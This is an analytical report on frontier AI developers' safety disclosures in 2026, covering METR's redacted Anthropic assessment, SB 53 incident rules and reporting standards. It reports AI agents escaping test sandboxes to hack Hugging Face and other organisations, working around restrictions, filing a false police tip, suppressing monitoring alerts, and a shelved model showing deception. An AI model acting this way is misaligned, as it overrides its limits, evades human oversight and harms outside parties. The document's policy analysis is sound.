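In the simple model of disclosure costs, more developers stay silent when publishing does them more harm, and fewer do when their audience cares more about safety. Stronger models probably increase both the harm and the audience's concern. Rivals can learn more from the results of a model that speeds up AI research than from those of a 2023 chatbot, and the public has more reason to want those results. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether companies will publish more or less as their models improve, and the answer may differ by kind of information.

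### Less time, more demand

Competition could reduce safety reporting by leaving firms less time for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released more than one major model between September and November 2026, so that was a likely time for firms to stop publishing cards if fast release cycles were going to end the practice. OpenAI published at least five cards or addenda in those months. Haste may instead reduce the amount of new testing behind each report. For instance, Google DeepMind saved time by relying on its tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash when it assessed Gemini 3.8 Flash, although that was not its stated reason.

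Outside reviewers have more trouble keeping up. The evaluator METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May and the matching section of the August report on 5 November, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the second review.

Officials have meanwhile asked for more disclosure. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The MP Chi Onwurah asked Britain's AI minister in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) whether the reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident.

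Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic did not make refusal a policy, since the November card for Fable 5.2 includes tests by the same institute.

Participation has risen in one survey of AI companies and fallen in another. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index completed its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said there had been little to no interest at first. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies willing to submit a report for Stanford's transparency index fell by more than half. Stanford's questions are far more detailed, which may explain the difference.

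### What METR found at Anthropic

A more serious argument that firms will say less is that their results become too useful to rivals. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could soon have models much more dangerous than any covered in its last report.

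*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the data covered both released and unreleased models.

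*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers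 lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

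Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but could redact any non-public information behind them. METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

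Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. They had less guidance on the gaps in the February risk report, which Anthropic wrote itself. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no specific redactions to comment on but pointed out that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

### The argument over the redactions

According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a better argument than ordinary trade secrecy, because if the speed of AI research is itself a danger, a detailed public account of how one company got faster would add to it. Withholding the details is also consistent with the call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to "pace the frontier". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's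 conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

Anthropic's commercial interest favours the same choice, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety reason mattered. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed the pressures on that judgement. It could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

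Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to share the omitted material, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne wrote back the same day, in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but did not think it justified withholding that material from a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with one another ahead of public safety.

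Byrne has the stronger argument here. Anthropic warns that other developers will read the material, but few of them would see a confidential copy. Even if members of parliament are badly placed to protect or interpret such data, Anthropic could offer it to the AI Security Institute, with which it already works.

Either way, the public would learn nothing more, which is a milder form of the worry that governments will want results kept secret. Europe's rules already require companies to send full model reports to regulators, and SB 53 allows redactions for national security. A government could go further and ask a company not to disclose what a model can do in a cyberattack, and the public might never hear of the request. But officials who sincerely want more scrutiny can also make reporting more private, as Byrne's proposal would.

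In at least one case, information useful to attackers has been easier to disclose than information useful to rivals. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR published the exercise in October, three months after the date of the latest version tested. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. A vulnerability is much less useful to attackers once it is patched, so delaying publication can remove most of the risk. But a better training method stays useful to rivals until they discover it themselves, which could take anywhere from a few weeks to years.

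### When tests stop separating models

Companies may also publish less hard evidence because they have less of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, but fifteen months later they scored too high for the test to distinguish between strong models. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, and it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Companies can go on publishing such scores, but readers won't be able to tell from them whether the latest model is slightly or far more capable than the last.

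The usual substitute is staff opinion. Anthropic's February risk report drew on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

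The autumn assessment, for example, describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's progress was about two times faster. The figures measure different things, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If Anthropic had published only the staff's figure, few readers could have guessed how loose the evidence was.

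Firms can also disclose more when their models saturate existing tests. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside companies. It then publishes some of that evidence. Developers also write new tests, such as OpenAI's Bio-Probe. So saturation doesn't have to make reports shorter or less informative. But people outside Anthropic can't repeat a study of its employees the way anyone with access to a model can repeat a public benchmark.

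### A threshold in a securities filing

A company that wants to sell its shares to the American public normally files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. The company has to describe the main risks to investors, who can sue over false or misleading statements. Going public could therefore lead a company to disclose information it would rather leave out of a system card.

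In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its statement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts.

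It is hard to know how much securities law contributed to the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. Investors would have wondered about a filing that ignored this. The admission also makes the company look good, since an investor may take faster progress as a reason to buy. A better test of the disclosure duty would be whether a company reports a finding that its model deceives users. And the admission rests on Anthropic's expectations, which outsiders can't test.

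A stock market listing also doesn't reliably lead companies to publish safety reports. Google's parent company and Meta had both been listed for years when Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late and Meta's card for Llama 4 came out thin. In companies of that size, the safety results for one model seldom matter much to the share price. Anthropic's business depends on its models, so its investors have more reason to care. Even then, the law protects investors, so a risk to the public counts only to the extent that it could also hurt the company.

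### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Proposals to pace AI development give companies another reason to publish, because they can hardly agree on a pace without a shared measure of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, and published OpenAI's own record as a first step.

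A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i, its log-perplexity over N tokens, also called its loss, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

A lower loss is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

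OpenAI measured these losses on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Before the release, outsiders didn't have the data to calculate this.

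The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text. Even so, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency".

Pachocki conceded that the disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic had given more weight to the same concern when it redacted METR's evidence earlier that month. The cases differ somewhat, because rivals can learn from a loss figure how fast OpenAI is progressing but not how it is doing so, whereas details of bottlenecks might help them decide what to work on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, still thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

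That remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase in which Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on the measure on 4 December, the day Anthropic refused Byrne the unredacted report. He offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

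OpenAI's record supports Kaplan on the first of these objections. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason, which the measure leaves out. A company that had to keep its loss above some limit could therefore try to improve its models in those ways instead.

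Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss per token of 0.8 and the second 1.0. Mowshowitz accepts this limitation and thinks the trend within each company's own models is what matters at first.

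Kaplan's reply, which came in less than two weeks, is some of the best evidence from 2026 that one company's openness can prompt another's. But both disclosures were about capability rather than safety. Pachocki's measure applies to a base model, before its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests or adds other safeguards, so two models with the same loss could respond very differently to someone planning an attack. Nor can the measure be used to predict when particular dangers will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit based on loss might still make AI safer by giving people more time, but it would not establish whether GPT-6.2 was safe to release.

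### Reporting without a promise to pause

Companies were publishing more about their capabilities but promising less about what they would do if those capabilities became dangerous. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Several of them are prominent critics of the industry, and the companies might well describe the changes differently.

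All four companies dropped such a commitment and went on reporting. In 2026, Anthropic started its series of risk reports and Meta published its long report on Muse Spark. This makes commercial sense, because a pause could make a company lose its place among the leaders, while a report takes some staff time and perhaps brings a week of bad press. A company under competitive pressure would give up the pledge before it gave up reporting, and might report more to soften the criticism.

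Weaker pledges could even make reports more honest. If a company has to stop work when a model crosses a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. When a crossing has smaller consequences, they can admit it more easily, as Anthropic did in its S-1 and OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. This is speculative, since both companies might have said the same under stricter rules.

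Readers may now learn that a model has reached a dangerous level without learning what the company must do about it. SB 53 doesn't fix this, because it requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but lets the developer rewrite it.

Companies sometimes pause without having firmly promised to. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In a question of 30 November, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the MP David Reed referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, but the minister's answer did not confirm that Anthropic had made one. If Reed was right, Anthropic held a model back after weakening its pledge, although delaying a release is a smaller step than halting development. Outsiders would have had little basis for predicting the decision or for complaining if Anthropic had released the model.

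### What grew and what shrank

Outsiders have published more assessments over time. METR's list of updates includes two reviews or tests of a particular developer's work from 2025, one of them the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and eight from 2026 up to 5 November. These counts are rough because the list leaves out some of METR's work, including the acceleration assessment. The eight from 2026 cover only two developers, with six on Anthropic and two on OpenAI, although METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

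In 2026, companies also published more figures on the pace of their progress and more of their own conclusions about it, including some that would worry many readers. They promised less about stopping. It is harder to say whether they published less of the underlying evidence. Even from the redacted version of METR's assessment, the public learned more about research inside Anthropic than it usually does from a system card. But as public benchmarks become too easy for the models, the most important evidence increasingly consists of internal records, which a company can keep private while publishing the conclusions it draws from them.

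## Models and incidents that release reports miss

Developers publish a system card when they release a model. The card need not mention models they keep for internal use, or accidents that happened while they were training and testing the released model. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to run more capable versions than the public gets, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Testers also deliberately weaken safeguards to find out the most a model can do. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic said a model undergoes safety testing before release "because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A model may therefore be most dangerous before its system card is published.

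### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. During the test, the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers.

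The hacking lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models had carried out the attack.

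One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale and had a system card. OpenAI rated its hacking skills High, one level below Critical, and the break-in does not contradict that rating because a stronger model also took part. The stronger model had no card, and the public would probably never have heard of it without the break-in. A week after its announcement, OpenAI said the stronger model was a research prototype for internal use that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated.

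OpenAI's announcement is only modest evidence of a norm, because Hugging Face had already gone public and its investigators might have traced the attack anyway. But OpenAI also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days, and METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Redwood Research, the inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, which OpenAI had described that month at the Black Hat security conference. So there had been accidents before July, and OpenAI gave that account of them only after its models had harmed another company.

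### What California requires after an incident

SB 53 has separate rules for accidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
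3. the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering such an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

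The break-in did not fit any of the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. Apart from its scale, though, it was the type of event the Act is meant to address, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model.

The fourth category is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena consider each of its elements. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the facts public in July did not show whether they tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. However, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The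 last element is the most difficult, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of one that kills dozens of people. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the hack below the reporting threshold.

Under SB 53, a developer has to determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows greater risk, before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that the developer often can't know this until someone has investigated. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures, even if no one has been harmed. A wider definition would bring in more trivial reports, but filling in a one-paragraph form is a small burden.

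SB 53's other duties did not fill the gap. The prototype needed no transparency report because OpenAI had not made it available to third parties. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Because these summaries cover assessments rather than accidents, a near miss appears only if the company has assessed it as a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report applies only when a company has done an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones.

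The public does not see the summaries or the incident reports because both are exempt from California's Public Records Act. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents every year. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep the companies anonymous.

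By 21 July, OpenAI had published more about the break-in than SB 53 would have required it to tell the state, even if the law had applied. This is discouraging evidence about the law, but it shows that companies' disclosure of incidents in 2026 was largely voluntary.

### What other companies found

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, as Willison (2026) noted on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the models were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The third was an internal research model that Anthropic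 did not intend for general release, so it would not have needed a card either.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. This makes Anthropic's disclosure better evidence of a norm than OpenAI's, since Anthropic could more easily have handled the matter privately. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One company published and at least two rivals followed within days, much as Finnemore and Sikkink's account of imitation would predict.

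Anthropic later repeated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company called concerning. They did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to real situations. Simulating an incident involving one model can provide information about its successors.

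Other developers' silence does not mean that they have had no such incidents, as KQED pointed out in July. In Dye's model of disclosure, outsiders can't tell a company that has no bad news from one that is hiding it. Here, the company itself may not know about an incident. Anthropic missed the April incident for about three months and found it only by reading old records, and a developer that never searches its records could miss similar incidents entirely.

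On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described more cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

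In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The July review had covered only cybersecurity tests.

A false tip to the police falls far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53. The reporting duty also applies only to frontier models, and a small model such as Haiku was very probably trained with too little computation to count as one. The Act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

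### The attempt to extend the law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

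News reports of the request stressed monitoring and security more than disclosure. A developer that monitors its models would at least know about its accidents. Anthropic did not know about its own for some time. But if developers only had to monitor their models, the public might still not hear what they found.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary but argued that the extra expense could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had warned the governor a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb the costs of compliance. The objection would be stronger if the new duties applied to every frontier developer, as SB 53's incident rules do, than if they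 applied only to large developers, as its safety-framework rules do.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment is known to have passed. On 9 September, Pho was still saying that the law did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September, according to Pho, Wiener was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted his original bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

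### A lawsuit that draws on disclosures

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on other laws. He first subpoenaed OpenAI (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), then sued it on 16 November. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety and became a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he calls risky. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published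 since July.

Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own publications against it, including an early October report that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That finding comes closer to SB 53's fourth category than the break-in did, because it directly concerns a developer's control over its own models. It would still qualify only if the agents had used deception and shown materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed an incident report, the public has no right to see it.

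A lawyer at a rival company could read the complaint as a reason to publish less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Europe may provide another example. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. In December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue, however, that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the AI Act.

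But silence has legal risks too. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, which he says is why the full extent of its violations is unknown. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI could not have counted on silence to prevent an inquiry. Anthropic's position was different because two of its three victims had noticed nothing. If the Commission investigates Anthropic, developers in a similar position will have more reason to settle with victims privately.

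### A model that never came out

A company can shelve a model without any outsider knowing, whereas accidents tend to leave a victim who may complain. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

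The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release. It also shows a weakness of system cards as evidence, because they mostly describe models that a company has judged fit to release. Someone who assessed OpenAI's alignment work only from its cards might not be able to tell whether one model in ten fails or one in two. Medical researchers have a similar problem when journals publish mainly successful trials.

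The public learned that GPT-6.1 Astra existed and roughly what was wrong with it. To judge the risk, outsiders would also need to know how badly it performed, whether staff kept using it, and what OpenAI changed before releasing GPT-6.2. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish any of this, though the company has sometimes volunteered such information. It said what it had done with the prototype in the Hugging Face case, and it announced in August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that the model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold.

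A full report on every abandoned model would be excessive. Developers train many experimental models, most of them presumably weak, and details of a failed one could reveal a company's plans to rivals. These objections are much weaker for a model that employees use every day and that is more capable than anything on the market.

### Reporting by the calendar

Some AI safety researchers therefore argue that developers should not tie disclosure to releases. One reason they give is that companies hurry to launch, so if a report can delay a launch, staff will finish it on time at the expense of quality. Google and xAI dealt with this pressure in 2025 by publishing their model cards late. SB 53 now forbids that for covered models, so companies short of time have to do less thorough work instead. Arnold and Llerena report that METR and similar organisations also favour periodic reports, because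 these save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

The researchers also think that most of the danger comes from internal deployment. By the time a company releases a model, its employees have probably used it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. Tying every safety duty to release encourages people to think a model is harmless until then. It may even give a company a reason to keep its best model private to avoid scrutiny.

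Their alternative is for companies to report every quarter or, less ambitiously, within about a month of each release. The next quarterly report would have to cover any model that a company had used internally for longer than a set period and that was clearly more capable than those on sale. The rule could apply only above a certain capability level, and companies could wait a few months before publishing to reveal less about upcoming products. A report for July to September 2026 might then have covered both the Hugging Face prototype and GPT-6.1 Astra.

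A scheduled report can arrive after the danger it describes. A company could finish a model the day after one report and use it internally for almost three months before the next. Requiring a report before internal use would close that gap, but companies would have to rush their reports again and would resist the requirement much more. Supporters of a schedule argue that results from an earlier model are reasonable evidence about a later one if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin. Ideally, the safeguards should handle any model the company is likely to train in the next six months.

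This reply depends on how fast progress is. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a margin designed to last six months lasts about three, so quarterly reports would leave almost no slack. The researchers accept that faster progress would require more frequent reports.

Enforcement is also difficult because outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not which models its staff use or for how long. A company could leave a model out of its report, or decide that it was not clearly more capable than its predecessor. SB 53's computation threshold has the same weakness. But a missing quarterly report would be easy to spot, and the company could not excuse it by calling a release experimental.

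Quarterly reports also can't replace incident reports. Hugging Face needed to know within days who had attacked it, not at the end of the quarter. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where speed matters and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. Quarterly reports wouldn't help a customer who has to decide in the week of a launch whether to use a new model, so release cards would still be useful.

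Anthropic's risk reports already follow much of this plan, since they come out on a schedule and can cover unreleased models. The February and August editions were six months apart, at the long end of the range the company had announced. Some other developers have done pilot risk assessments with METR, but these are not regular published reports.

California has put a similar schedule into law with the three-monthly summaries of risk from internal use, but these are confidential, even within government. SB 53 expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but it has no such provision for the summaries and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions of this kind confusing, because assessments of internal use are among the most likely sources of information that matters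 for national security.

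## Whether outsiders can check what is reported

Even a timely report on the right models is of little use if readers can't tell a sound result from a weak one. In April 2025 OpenAI published a score of 59% for its o3 model on a virology test about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The older o1 had the same score, so o3 seemed to be no better at this work. But OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every right answer, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have stopped distinguishing between the two models.

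### What a reader needs to know about a test

Readers also need some idea of what the test questions are like. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" but gives no example, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Publishing one question, with any dangerous detail removed, would help a great deal and keep the rest of the test secret.

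A low score is difficult to interpret unless the developer explains how hard its testers tried to draw out the ability, a process called elicitation. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, no tools or too little time to reason. It may also have refused to answer because its safeguards were on. If a company publishes only results with safeguards on, the model looks safer than it will be once somebody finds a way round them. Readers also need to know which version the company tested, because an early version may be weaker than the one it releases.

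Outsiders also need to know what counts as a high score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with older Gemini models, not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the virology comparison favors the model because the experts had faced a harder format.

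Finally, a developer should state in advance which result would change its decision. Otherwise it can explain away almost any score after the fact.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a checklist after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks with scores. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

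- threat relevance: the danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question;
- construction and grading: the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers;
- elicitation: the exact version tested, the safeguards in place, and the techniques used to get the best performance;
- performance: typical scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions;
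- baseline: human scores, or a reason for not having them and some other comparison;
- interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts of near-term performance, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

A report can satisfy each STREAM criterion fully, partly or not at all. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could score well with a clear account of a test that was far too easy.

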